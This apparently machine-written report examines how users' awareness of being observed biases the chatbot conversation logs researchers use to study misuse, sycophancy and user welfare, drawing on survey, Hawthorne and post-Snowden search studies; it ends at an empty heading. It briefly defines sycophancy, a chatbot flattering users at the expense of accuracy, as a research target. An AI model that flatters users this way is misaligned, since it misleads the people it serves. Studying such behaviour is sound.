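# How awareness of being observed distorts the chatbot logs used to study AI behavior and harm

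## How being observed can change a conversation log

A usage log is a stored record of conversations between users and an AI system, with details such as the time, the model and the account. Companies and outside researchers study usage logs to learn how people use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and what harm results. But users often know or suspect that someone else may read what they type. Social scientists call a change in behavior caused by such knowledge or suspicion the observer effect. In research settings, they often call it the Hawthorne effect, after a factory where researchers studied the workers. When the effect is present, a log differs from the conversations people would have had in private, so counts based on it are somewhat wrong.

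Chatbot conversations may be especially prone to observer effects. Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, argues that people like chatbots partly because talking to one seems private and free of judgment, so confiding becomes harder for users who come to believe there is a hidden reader. Saha, a computer scientist, offers no measurements from chatbots to support this argument.

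### What a log holds and who may read it

ChatGPT users can export their own histories. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used a method called data donation, collecting these exports from 300 paid volunteers. An export contains the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, identifiers for each conversation and message, the time of creation and the model used. Donors could add the files they had uploaded and a list of the replies they had rated. OpenAI holds more data than the export contains. The May version of its *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the IP address, browser, device, time zone and country, along with the name and payment details on the account. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has a similar list that also includes the model's thinking steps and data from connected apps.

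Software usually screens chatbot conversations before a person reads them. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems scan ChatGPT for signs of rule-breaking and pass what they flag to trained staff, who can ban the account. The company notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. Google also has people read a subset of Gemini chats to judge the quality of the answers, and it asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes a similar request that appeared when the writer opened Gemini. A user who complies is self-censoring, which means leaving something out or softening it because someone may read it. Rumors and accusations can also make users self-censor. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers'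 Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review conversations without consent. Even if the allegation is wrong, it may change what people type, because the observer effect depends on what they believe.

Police and litigants seek the logs much less often. OpenAI reported 75 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025 (*Report on Government Requests for User Data*) and 146 in the first half of 2026 (*Trust & transparency*). Saha put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. In criminal cases, the logs often came from phones that their owners had let officers search. So the risk to any one user is tiny, but the cases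 make news. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release, with only narrow redactions, of ChatGPT conversations with the 18-year-old who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

Many users' conversations are more likely to be read by someone they know. Under OpenAI's policy, administrators of a business account can open its members' conversations. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot open the teenager's conversations. People who share a subscription can usually see each other's chats in the sidebar. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared AI accounts and interviewed 36. Of those interviewed, 30 admitted opening other people's conversations.

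Some researchers who study chatbot logs work inside the companies, some use donated histories, and some use public collections such as WildChat, which came from a third-party chatbot whose users knew in advance that their conversations would be shared. Much of this research concerns misuse, sycophancy or welfare. Misuse analysts look for people who want help with violence, fraud or other harm. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. To measure it in real use, researchers want conversations in which people bring their own plans, quarrels and drafts, along with users' ratings of the replies. Welfare studies examine how the conversations affect the user's own health and relationships. Karnam and colleagues, for example, sorted the donated conversations by topic, found that health was the most common at 10.1%, and tracked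 how often people treated ChatGPT as a companion. All of this work relies on conversations that a person might well want to keep from an employer, a spouse or a stranger.

### From a thought to a row in a dataset

Suppose a woman has been taking her late father's leftover painkillers to get to sleep, and she wonders whether she is becoming dependent on them. If she were certain that nobody could look, she would open her work ChatGPT account, ask in plain words and leave the chat in her history. Some weeks later, an analyst would draw a sample of conversations that happened to include hers. A classifier, a program (often a language model) that sorts conversations into categories, would file it under health, or perhaps under drug misuse, and add one to that category's count. Knowing that someone might read the chat can disrupt this sequence at five points.

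People who think others might read their chats may leave some questions unasked. An interviewee of Song and colleagues wanted a chatbot to tell fortunes from a birthdate but held back because others used the account: "I think about asking, then stop myself." Logs don't record unasked questions, so the only evidence comes from asking people. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 28.8% of those who used chatbots at work reported keeping sensitive information out of them, as did 36.7% of leisure users. Some of these respondents may have had nothing sensitive to enter, or may have been following an employer's rule, rather than fearing that someone would read their chats.

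She may reword her question, for example by asking how long "a patient" can safely take the drug. In the same survey, 22.3% of the work users reported always altering sensitive inputs before entering them. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) shows how quickly awareness can lead to such changes. Ten people did tasks with a chatbot, and eight showed no sign of protecting the sensitive details in their task material. When a privacy panel pointed out such details in their messages, some participants began removing them by hand within the session. The study is very small and the researchers supplied the tasks, so people may treat their own secrets differently.

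She may take the question to another service or account. Some of the account-sharers Song and colleagues interviewed had set up separate free accounts for a few private conversations. ChatGPT also has a temporary mode, which keeps a chat out of the user's history, and OpenAI normally deletes these chats within 30 days. But people also bring sensitive questions to chatbots because asking someone they know feels riskier. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, describes a respondent who was still in the closet and so asked an AI, rather than a friend, about sexual orientation. Others in the study, who also wanted to avoid exposure, distrusted the chatbots' privacy and didn't raise such subjects with them.

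A user may ask a question, read the answer and delete the chat. The effect on a study depends on whose copy the analyst has. If she exports her history a year later, the chat will be missing. The company's copy may last longer. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons, and Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. An analysis of the company's copy the next morning could therefore still include the chat. Whether people delete chats also depends on who else uses the phone. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a menstrual-health chatbot, reports that one participant deleted messages as soon as she had read them and another deleted the chat when the study ended. Three others kept theirs because they shared the phone only with a female relative.

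Finally, she may change what she writes because of who she expects to read it. This is called an audience effect, and it can add conversations as well as remove them. One of the interviewees in Korea polished the wording of requests for English practice to make a better impression on co-users. Another had fought with a girlfriend who could see the account, and asked the chatbot whether the girlfriend was the one at fault. She read the message and objected. Song and colleagues treat it as written with an audience in mind, though the interviewee's own words don't quite establish that. If they are right, a researcher studying sycophancy would have recorded the message as a request for reassurance from the chatbot, when the man was partly arguing with his girlfriend.

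None of these interviews can show how common the behavior is. Song and colleagues recruited through acquaintances, social media and university communities, and the people observing their interviewees were mostly family, friends and colleagues. A reviewer at a distant company may worry people far less. There is also plenty of evidence that people disclose sensitive information to chatbots. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents regarded chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet many had discussed their health, money or mental health with ChatGPT. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) found that 8 of 22 participants deliberately limited what they disclosed, while 4 found it easier to open up because they were talking to an AI. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Missouri student who damaged 17 cars and asked ChatGPT the same night, "Is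 there any way they could know it was me". Court files are a poor guide to the typical user, though, because a suspect who decided not to type the question doesn't appear in them.

### Selection that has nothing to do with awareness

Some gaps in a log would remain even if every user had perfect privacy, because of ordinary selection bias, the error that arises when the people or conversations in a study differ from those left out. Karnam and colleagues note that coding makes up a larger share of Claude use in Anthropic's figures than of ChatGPT use in OpenAI's, probably because Claude is good at it. A log that comes mostly from programmers will contain few questions about painkillers, even if nobody holds back. The sample Karnam and colleagues used is also skewed. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, 61% were men, and only four of the 300 were 65 or older.

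To check whether awareness of being observed caused a gap in the logs, imagine that every user is certain no one can read them. If the gap would still be there, awareness did not cause it. This test is harder to apply when people decide whether to donate their chat histories. Someone who refuses out of embarrassment is missing because of awareness, even if they never thought about researchers while chatting. Others may refuse because the five-dollar payment for donating is too little for the trouble, which has nothing to do with awareness. An analyst who has only the donated data cannot tell which reason kept a person out.

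### The arithmetic of missing conversations

Not asking, going elsewhere and deleting all take a conversation out of the dataset, so a single number can cover them. The retention probability is the chance that a conversation a person would have had unobserved ends up in the log that researchers analyze. Let p be the true share of conversations that are sensitive, r1 the retention probability of sensitive conversations, and r0 that of all the others. The sensitive conversations in the log then amount to p·r1 of the original total and the others to (1 − p)·r0, which gives:

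logged share = p·r1 / (p·r1 + (1 − p)·r0)

In an invented example, people would have had 10,000 conversations in private, 200 of them (2%) sensitive. If half of the sensitive conversations (r1 = 0.5) and 90% of the others (r0 = 0.9) reach the log, it contains 100 sensitive conversations and 8,820 others. Sensitive conversations then make up about 1.1% of the log, a little over half their true share.

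Now suppose that people have the same troubles as before, and just as many, but a widely reported court case makes some of them more careful and r1 drops to 0.4. The log now holds 80 sensitive conversations out of 8,900, about 0.9%. An analyst comparing the two periods would see a fall of a fifth and might wrongly credit a new safety feature or conclude that fewer people were in trouble.

When p is small, the logged share is roughly p multiplied by r1/r0, so the bias depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two probabilities. If r1 equals r0, there is no bias, however low both are. For example, a scare that halved the number of conversations of every kind would leave the percentages correct. The formula also applies to ordinary selection, since the reason a conversation is missing doesn't affect the result. Awareness of being observed is especially troublesome in comparisons over time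 because a news story can change r1 within days.

The log can also overstate the true share. This could happen on a free, anonymous site where people test a chatbot's limits but do their everyday work elsewhere. If r1 = 0.6 and r0 = 0.3, a true share of 2% would appear as about 3.9% in the log. Conversations that people stage for a reader also distort the share, but they have no retention probability because they have no private counterpart. If the log in the first example also contained 100 staged conversations that looked sensitive, the share would rise from 1.1% to 2.2%. That is close to the true 2% only by coincidence, since half of the conversations counted as sensitive would be staged.

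When people reword a sensitive question, the conversation stays in the log, but the classifier may misread it. Suppose that 20 of the 100 sensitive conversations that reached the log in the first example were disguised as questions about a patient or a character in a novel. If the classifier files those 20 under nursing or fiction, the analyst counts 80 sensitive conversations out of 8,920, which is again about 0.9%. The same published figure can therefore result from people staying silent or from people changing their phrasing. A better classifier or a careful human reader might recover some of the disguised questions, but neither can recover a question that nobody typed. Disguise also changes the chatbot's replies. If the question is about a patient, the answer will be too, so a researcher who later looks for flattery or signs of distress is studying a reply to a somewhat different question.

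## What survey research found about sensitive answers and observation

When a chatbot user disguises a question or never types it, nobody can look up what the user would otherwise have asked. Survey researchers have a similar problem with embarrassing questions, but they have worked on it for decades and can sometimes check what a respondent really did.

Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed the evidence on topics such as illegal drugs, abortion and sex, and found that misreporting was quite common. When researchers compared answers with clinical evidence of drug use, 30% to 70% of confirmed users had underreported it. This is social desirability bias, the tendency to report or show what others approve of and to hide what they disapprove of. Tourangeau and Yan concluded that the bias depends largely on the situation, meaning whether the respondent has anything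 embarrassing to report and how the survey works. Early psychologists had treated it as a fixed trait, stronger in some people than in others. In Tourangeau and Yan's view, people edit their answers more or less deliberately, to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble with a third party.

Tourangeau and Yan pooled seven experiments on drug questions and found that people admitted to more when they filled in the answers themselves than when an interviewer asked the questions. According to Ting Yan's 2016 slides for the National Academies, people are also less likely to join a survey on a sensitive topic, especially if they have something to hide. Among those who do join a survey, about a quarter skip questions about income.

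Privacy doesn't remove every motive for distorting an answer. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) distinguish fear of material consequences, such as a fine or a lost job, from worry about what other people will think and reluctance to admit something to oneself. That last motive operates even when respondents are certain that nobody can identify them. Promising anonymity may even increase distortion by alerting people to how sensitive the question is.

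The size of the bias varies widely. In studies of business tax evasion and social security fraud that Bursztyn and colleagues collected, self-reports were less than half the true figure. But a meta-analysis by Graeme Blair and colleagues, summarized in PoliSciData's *Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, found that the bias was often below 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible. It covered 30 years of list experiments, which let people admit to something without revealing their individual answer.

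### Checking answers against records

In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau randomly assigned recent university graduates to answer questions from a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web form. Some questions were about facts the university had on file that graduates might prefer not to mention, such as poor grades. Graduates who used the web form reported more of this sensitive information, and answered more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer. Results for the automated voice system fell in between.

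This result is more persuasive than most comparisons of its kind because the researchers could check answers against the university's files. Suppose they had known only that 12% of the web group and 8% of the telephone group admitted to failing a course. The web group might have been more honest, or it might have included more people who had failed, because such graduates were willing to complete a web form but quick to hang up on an interviewer. With the files, the researchers could identify the people in each group who had really failed and count how many of them said so.

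Some admissions are mistakes, which is a problem for the many researchers who have no such files and assume that the method drawing the most admissions is the most truthful. If 100 of 1,000 business owners have evaded tax, a direct question might get 50 of them to admit it. A more elaborate method, meant to protect their privacy, might get the same 50 admissions plus 40 from honest owners who misunderstood the instructions. Its estimate of 9% would be closer to the true 10%, but it would not have drawn the truth from any more evaders. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a real case among firms in Uganda, where about 18% of the reports of tax evasion from a list experiment were false, against 5% with a direct question. However, 85% of the firms that had evaded tax denied it when asked directly.

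Records also show that errors tend to make respondents look better. In the studies that Bursztyn and colleagues collected, people who had done something disreputable often denied it, while people who hadn't done it rarely claimed to have. If carelessness were the only cause, false confessions would be about as common as false denials. The pattern was reversed for creditable acts such as voting. One of these studies, a Norwegian experiment around the 2019 local election, randomly assigned people to a telephone or web interview and compared their answers with the official record of who had voted. Overreporting of voting was 4.2% by telephone and 2.8% on the web. Underreporting was 0.3% in both, so talking to an interviewer seems to have increased only overreporting.

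These percentages are small. Over five decades of Norwegian election surveys, 96% of answers about voting matched the register, so most people told the truth about a mildly embarrassing matter even when a stranger asked.

### Telling a computer

In the best-known experiment on candor toward a conversational machine, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California (2014) tested a virtual human, an animated character that interviews people from a screen. According to Hatmaker, in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, they brought 239 adults into a lab for a simulated clinic intake interview for new patients. They told some participants that a computer ran the character and others that a human did.

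Participants who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of revealing things about themselves and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* quotes the researchers as attributing this candor to "the sense that no one is observing or judging".

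People might also open up because software behaves differently from a person, perhaps by being slower or more predictable. *It's Only a Computer*, a companion paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, tested this possibility by having humans secretly run the character in some interviews and software run it in others, regardless of what participants had been told. Participants' beliefs about who was in control affected how much they resisted disclosure and tried to look good, while the real operator affected only how usable they found the system.

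A humanlike appearance alone doesn't seem to bring the inhibition back. In *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2001) varied the design of a web survey with 3,047 respondents. Some saw a picture of a researcher at several points, and some received more personal feedback than others. The team found little support for the theory that such features make people respond as they would to a human.

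So candor toward a chatbot may depend on believing that no person is behind it, and it could shrink when users learn that staff read some of the chats. But participants who believed in a human operator thought that someone was following the interview as they spoke, whereas a chatbot company's reviewer reads a small fraction of conversations, often later, and has no part in them. Everyone in the experiment had also come to a university lab to take part in research, so even the people who thought they were alone with a computer presumably expected researchers to examine the results, and they still opened up. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of a live listener than about that of someone who reads the log later.

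The experiment also did not establish that participants' answers were true. USC Today reported that participants were more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was observing them, but the published measures concern fear, self-presentation and apparent willingness to talk. A person can feel at ease with an interviewer and still not mention a drinking habit. Records like those Kreuter and colleagues had would have shown whether the answers were true.

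### The Hawthorne studies and their reassessment

Being observed may change what people do as well as what they say about it. The most famous evidence comes from the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric telephone equipment factory in Cicero, Illinois. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils, to see whether brighter light made them more productive. In the account that later textbooks repeated, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the women were responding to the attention.

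Nobody had formally analyzed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and scholars believed they had been destroyed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The first year fits the legend fairly well. Output climbed to about 10% above its starting level and declined when the experiments stopped for the summer. But in the second round, the engineers changed the lights in only one of the three rooms, and output rose substantially in the others too. The next summer it fell in all three, which suggests that people simply worked more slowly in summer.

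Output jumped after each change in lighting, but the engineers made the changes on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every new arrangement began on a Monday. Output was very low on Saturdays and rose sharply on Mondays, and it rose just as much in weeks when nobody had changed the lights.

Levitt and List did find weak signs of an effect, though a much subtler one than textbooks describe. In one of their statistical models, output was 3% to 4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began. Workers also responded more to experimenters' changes to the lighting than to natural changes in daylight. The experiments covered so few rooms that other causes are hard to rule out.

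Better evidence has to come from studies designed for the purpose. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 of them, all but one in the health sciences. Some tested whether answering questions about a behavior changes it. Others tested whether people, often health workers, act differently when they know someone is observing or studying them. Twelve of the 19 found a statistically significant effect of some kind. Five clearly found none, and two were probably too small to detect one.

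The review reports the average effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a behavior with and without the research. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.17 across the studies that the reviewers could combine, and 1.21 across those on being observed or studied. If half of a group would do something unobserved, a ratio of 1.21 means about 55% would do it when observed. For the five randomized trials in the calculation, the ratio was only 1.06, with a margin of error that included no effect. McCambridge and colleagues advise caution about all these averages because the studies tested such different things. Few of the studies showed effects lasting more than six months.

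They also found no single mechanism. The usual explanation is that people guess what the researchers expect and conform to it. Many of the positive results fit this, but so do many of the studies that found no effect. Some questions may have made people think about a subject for the first time, which could change their behavior even if they didn't care who read the answers. In *Research participation effects*, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) proposed the title phrase as a broader label for how taking part in research affects people.

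McCambridge and colleagues suspect that researchers most often invoke the Hawthorne effect after the fact, to explain a result they didn't expect. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) came to the subject this way, as they describe in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*. They had run a trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose both with and without the materials, while public health data showed a decline. They wondered whether the trial itself had caused the rise, searched the literature and found that definitions of the effect were unclear or absent. Someone who sees sensitive chatbot conversations become less common after a privacy scandal could just as easily credit the Hawthorne effect, and would need a comparison group to test that explanation.

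### Students who say they don't use AI

Social desirability bias also affects surveys about AI use. Their estimates can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same kind of setting. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, investigated whether shame was part of the reason. They anonymously surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about whether and how often they used AI, then asked them the same questions about their peers.

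The reasoning behind this method is that a student who is ashamed of using AI has no need to hide other students' use. Since the respondents belong to the student body, their answers about themselves and their peers should roughly agree if everyone is honest and well informed. But about 60% said they used AI, while about 90% said their peers did. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas added that respondents typically put other students' use at four to five days a week, while the most common answer about their own was zero to one. Imas would expect the opposite gap in a workplace that encourages AI, where people might exaggerate their own use.

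The researchers then described the gap to another 98 undergraduates and asked what could explain it. According to The Hechinger Report, these students said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone, and one mentioned fear of expulsion. Imas concludes that the true figure is much closer to 90% than to 60%, but acknowledges that nobody knows it for certain.

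That conclusion seems too strong. The researchers themselves note that students may overestimate their peers' use because they often hear about ChatGPT and see it open on others' laptops. The question's wording may also have widened the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of respondents believed that "the average student on campus uses AI". If 60% of students used it, the average student would be a user, and an honest, well-informed group could all say so. The question about days per week avoids this problem, but it still depends on students knowing what their peers do.

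*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at another elite college, found a much smaller gap. Students there guessed on average that 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 61.6% reported using it themselves. This comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the 61.6% includes students who used AI only occasionally. Counting only regular users would make the gap larger. Students at Chicago quite plausibly underreported their use, but the 30-point difference doesn't show by how much. To measure that, researchers would need to compare what people say with their chat histories, as some studies using donated logs now do.

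### From answers to prompts

Some of these findings carry over to chatbot logs. Concealment is concentrated among people with something to hide, so the retention probability is likely lower for sensitive conversations than for others. Concealment also depends on who people think will see their answers, so logs collected under different privacy terms may not be comparable.

Hiding something from a questioner is different from hiding it from a chatbot. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom concealed their AI use from classmates and instructors. Eight felt comfortable being open around certain people, such as close friends. Students closed tabs or dimmed their screens when the wrong person was near, but they still used the chatbot, and dimming a screen removes nothing from the log. Such a student might deny using AI in a survey while the company's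 servers held a full record of the conversations.

Chatbot users also have different incentives from survey respondents. A respondent who falsely denies taking drugs usually loses nothing by it, but a user who leaves relevant facts out of a prompt tends to get a worse answer. If the woman worried about her father's painkillers doesn't mention how many she takes or for how long, a chatbot can tell her little about her own risk of dependence. This incentive to be candid may help explain why many people tell chatbots things they consider sensitive.

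How much she loses by holding back depends on what she leaves out. She loses nothing by omitting her name and employer, which are irrelevant to the question. If she doesn't ask at all, she loses the chatbot's answer, though she may be able to get one from a pharmacist. Some users get a reply they like better by omitting facts. A man who wants to hear that he was right in a quarrel might not mention that he started it. If he leaves that out purely to spare his own feelings, which is the self-image motive that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, he would write the same prompt in complete privacy. The omission would then not be an observer effect, but it would still mislead a researcher trying to judge whether the chatbot had flattered him.

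A tax evader who lies to a survey stays in the sample and adds a false "no" to the results. A survey team can also count the people who refused to take part or skipped a question, but a chatbot log doesn't show how many people held something back. For this reason, and because the stakes and audience are so different, an analyst can't correct a log with a survey figure such as the 85% of Ugandan tax evaders who denied evading tax.

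## Search and social media logs before and after people learned they were watched

Records from search engines, Wikipedia and Facebook resemble chatbot logs more closely than survey answers do, because people create them while using a service for their own purposes, and those who hold back leave fewer records. Sometimes users learn on a known date that someone is watching, and researchers can compare the records from before and after.

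The most studied date is June 6, 2013, when the Guardian began publishing classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The documents described PRISM, a program through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained data from nine companies, including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. The surveillance had been going on for years, but now millions of people knew about it. If some of them stopped looking up lawful subjects that might attract suspicion, that would be an example of a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activity because they fear being watched or punished.

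### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for such a fall in the traffic to English Wikipedia. The US Department of Homeland Security has a list of keywords for monitoring social media, and Penney found 48 articles that matched its terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". The list was a convenient source of subjects that might feel risky, whether or not readers knew about it. To check that the subjects did feel risky, Penney had 415 people rate them online. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average answer was 2.62 when asked how likely they would be to avoid a subject if they knew the government was monitoring people's activities. That is below the midpoint, so many of the articles probably felt only mildly risky.

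The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views were 19.5% lower after the disclosures than before, but traffic might have been falling anyway. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, a design that fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

monthly views = b0 + b1·t + b2·after + b3·s + error

Here t counts months from the start of the data, "after" switches from 0 to 1 at the event, and s counts months since the event. b1 is the original slope, b2 is the sudden jump or drop, and b3 is the change in slope. A steady decline that began long before the event would show up in b1 and leave b2 near zero.

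With all 48 articles included, monthly views immediately dropped by 995,085, about a third of the May total, and the trend did not change significantly. Penney also analyzed the data without the article on Hamas, which usually had about 72,000 views a month but drew 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. Without that article, the immediate drop was 693,617 views, or just under 25%, and the trend reversed from growth of about 41,000 views each month to a decline of about 26,000.

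The evidence for a lasting decline depends on removing an article whose traffic followed a war. Removing it is reasonable, but its spike came in July 2014, the second-to-last month in the data, where it can tilt the later trend line a great deal. The sudden drop appears with or without the article.

Something else could have reduced Wikipedia's traffic that June. To test this, Penney compared the 30 terrorism articles that had the highest sensitivity ratings and no extreme traffic spikes with articles that readers would have less reason to fear opening. Some of the comparison articles were about US security agencies, and others were about infrastructure, such as bridges and electricity.

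| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | 26% | Turned from growth to decline |
| 23 on domestic security | About 19%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2%, not statistically significant | Earlier decline continued |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Growth continued |

Penney concludes that the disclosures affected only the terrorism articles. This is less clear when the security articles are considered, because their 19% fall was not far from the terrorism articles' 26% and may have been real, even though it was too noisy to be statistically significant. The gap was much wider after a correction for the tendency of neighboring months to resemble each other, with falls of 25% for the terrorism articles and 7% for the security articles.

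If the comparison articles show what would have happened to the terrorism articles anyway, the size of the chilling effect depends heavily on which comparison is right. Using the corrected figures, traffic to the terrorism articles was 0.75/0.93 of its expected level, a shortfall of about 19%. Using the uncorrected figures, it was 0.74/0.81, a shortfall of about 9%. With the infrastructure articles as the comparison, it was 0.74/0.98, a shortfall of about 24%.

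The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that Penney's study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could cause a gradual decline even if no one was afraid, but it is unlikely to cause a sudden drop in one month. It should also have affected the comparison articles, unless people curious about terrorism switched to phones faster than others. The comparison with Wikipedia as a whole is weaker, because Penney's figures for the whole site covered all platforms.

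News events are harder to rule out as a cause. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, so part of the drop in June may have been interest returning to normal. Articles about bridges would not have had the same rise and fall, and articles about security agencies might have had only part of it.

### Google searches in 11 countries

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) studied the same disclosures using searches from the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Their initial 282 terms included some from the Homeland Security list, 50 from Google's list of the top searches of 2013, and 101 potentially embarrassing terms suggested by people at a startup incubator in Massachusetts.

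Because the Homeland Security list includes innocuous words such as "agriculture", the researchers had nearly 6,000 people each rate one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the government or with a friend. They then tested whether searches for the riskier terms fell relative to searches for the others after June 6. A holiday or a change at Google that affected all searches equally would not change this comparison.

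Google Trends, the public tool that supplied the data, gives each term an index between 0 and 100 instead of a number of searches. The average was about 13. Terms with an above-average risk of getting the searcher in trouble with the government lost about 2 points relative to the rest, with a larger loss in the United States (3.3) than elsewhere (1.9). Terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell by half a point outside the United States but not measurably within it. People abroad presumably didn't expect the NSA to share their searches with their friends, so the news may have made them more careful about privacy in general.

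The researchers put the fall in government-sensitive searches at roughly 10%, while Penney quotes 5% from their work. Some press coverage made the fall sound far larger. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it a "wild exaggeration" to report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, when the research had found a small but definite change.

Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012, as if the disclosures had happened that June, and found no effect, which makes a seasonal pattern unlikely. When they used only the five weeks before and after the real disclosures, the drop in the United States was nearly as large as in the full-year analysis. The drop elsewhere was smaller, perhaps because people abroad took longer to absorb the news.

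When they also controlled for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA, the estimates stayed the same to the third decimal place, so they concluded that news coverage wasn't responsible. But this control could hardly have changed the result, because in any country and week the number of stories is the same for every search term. It can't account for news that makes people more interested in some terms than in others. The variety of terms is better support for their conclusion, since one storm or bombing would affect only a few of the 282.

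The choice of comparison terms is also a problem. Google compiled its list of top searches in December 2013, and some terms presumably made the list because of events after June. Searches for those terms would have risen anyway, making searches for the sensitive terms look lower by comparison. The ten-week analysis reduces this problem.

Neither Google's data nor Wikipedia's can show what individuals did. A fall of 10% could mean that everyone searched for risky subjects a little less, or that a few people stopped altogether. Some may have moved to more private search engines. DuckDuckGo, the best known, had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google by the end of 2013, but sensitive searches are also a small share of all searches, so a noticeable part of them could have moved there. Someone using the Google data to measure interest in a subject would then mistake a change of search engine for a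 loss of interest.

### A randomized experiment in Switzerland

Snowden's disclosures reached everyone at once, so researchers had to guess what the same people would have done without the news. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly choosing who read about surveillance and when. Dataveillance is their term for the automated, continuous collection and analysis of the traces people leave online.

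The study's 827 participants matched German-speaking Swiss internet users aged 16 and over in gender, age and education. Every three days for six weeks in 2023, each participant received a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both would mention data surveillance. For example, some participants read about new abortion bans in US states, while others read about women who deleted period-tracking apps because they feared their data could be used in connection with the bans. All participants believed the study was about reading news online.

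Each person received both kinds of material over the six weeks, so the researchers could compare each person's responses to the two. After reading about surveillance, participants were less comfortable sharing an opinion on the subject, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of saying they felt comfortable searching for information about it and pasting in a link they had found fell by 13%. Their odds of answering a personal question, rather than saying they weren't comfortable answering, fell by 23%. If half of the participants would otherwise have done each of these things, these drops would leave about 46.5% searching and 43.5% answering.

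These effects are small, but the surveillance material also raised people's average score for feeling watched only slightly, from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5. Swiss internet users already hear a lot about data collection. The effects also seem to have been mostly short-lived. People who happened to receive more of the surveillance material were somewhat less comfortable with searching overall, but not clearly less comfortable with sharing opinions or personal information.

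People's comfort with sharing opinions rose over the six weeks by slightly more than one surveillance article reduced it. Someone who compared only the first and last weeks would have concluded that the articles made people more open.

Women, older people and those with less education were less comfortable overall. The researchers found no sign that surveillance material affected these groups more than others, but they could test this properly only for sharing opinions, because the statistical models that compared people with themselves did not reach a solution for searching and disclosure. The effect on sharing opinions did seem to vary between individuals, with estimates ranging from a loss of about half a point to a small gain.

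In the spring of 2024, the researchers held focus groups with 33 participants. None had guessed the study's real subject, and most recognized their own behavior in the results. Some said they held back more in everyday life than in the study, because they had trusted the university running it. Festic and colleagues take this as a sign that the experiment underestimated the effect. They may be right, but participants said this after the researchers had shown them the results and explained the subject, which could have encouraged them to agree.

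A more serious limitation for research on logs is that the experiment mostly measured what people said about their comfort. A person can feel slightly less comfortable and still type the question. In their review of earlier research, Festic and colleagues describe a study of more than 7 million comments on German Facebook pages before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. The share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, but there was no other sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of comments.

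### Facebook posts before and after joining a study

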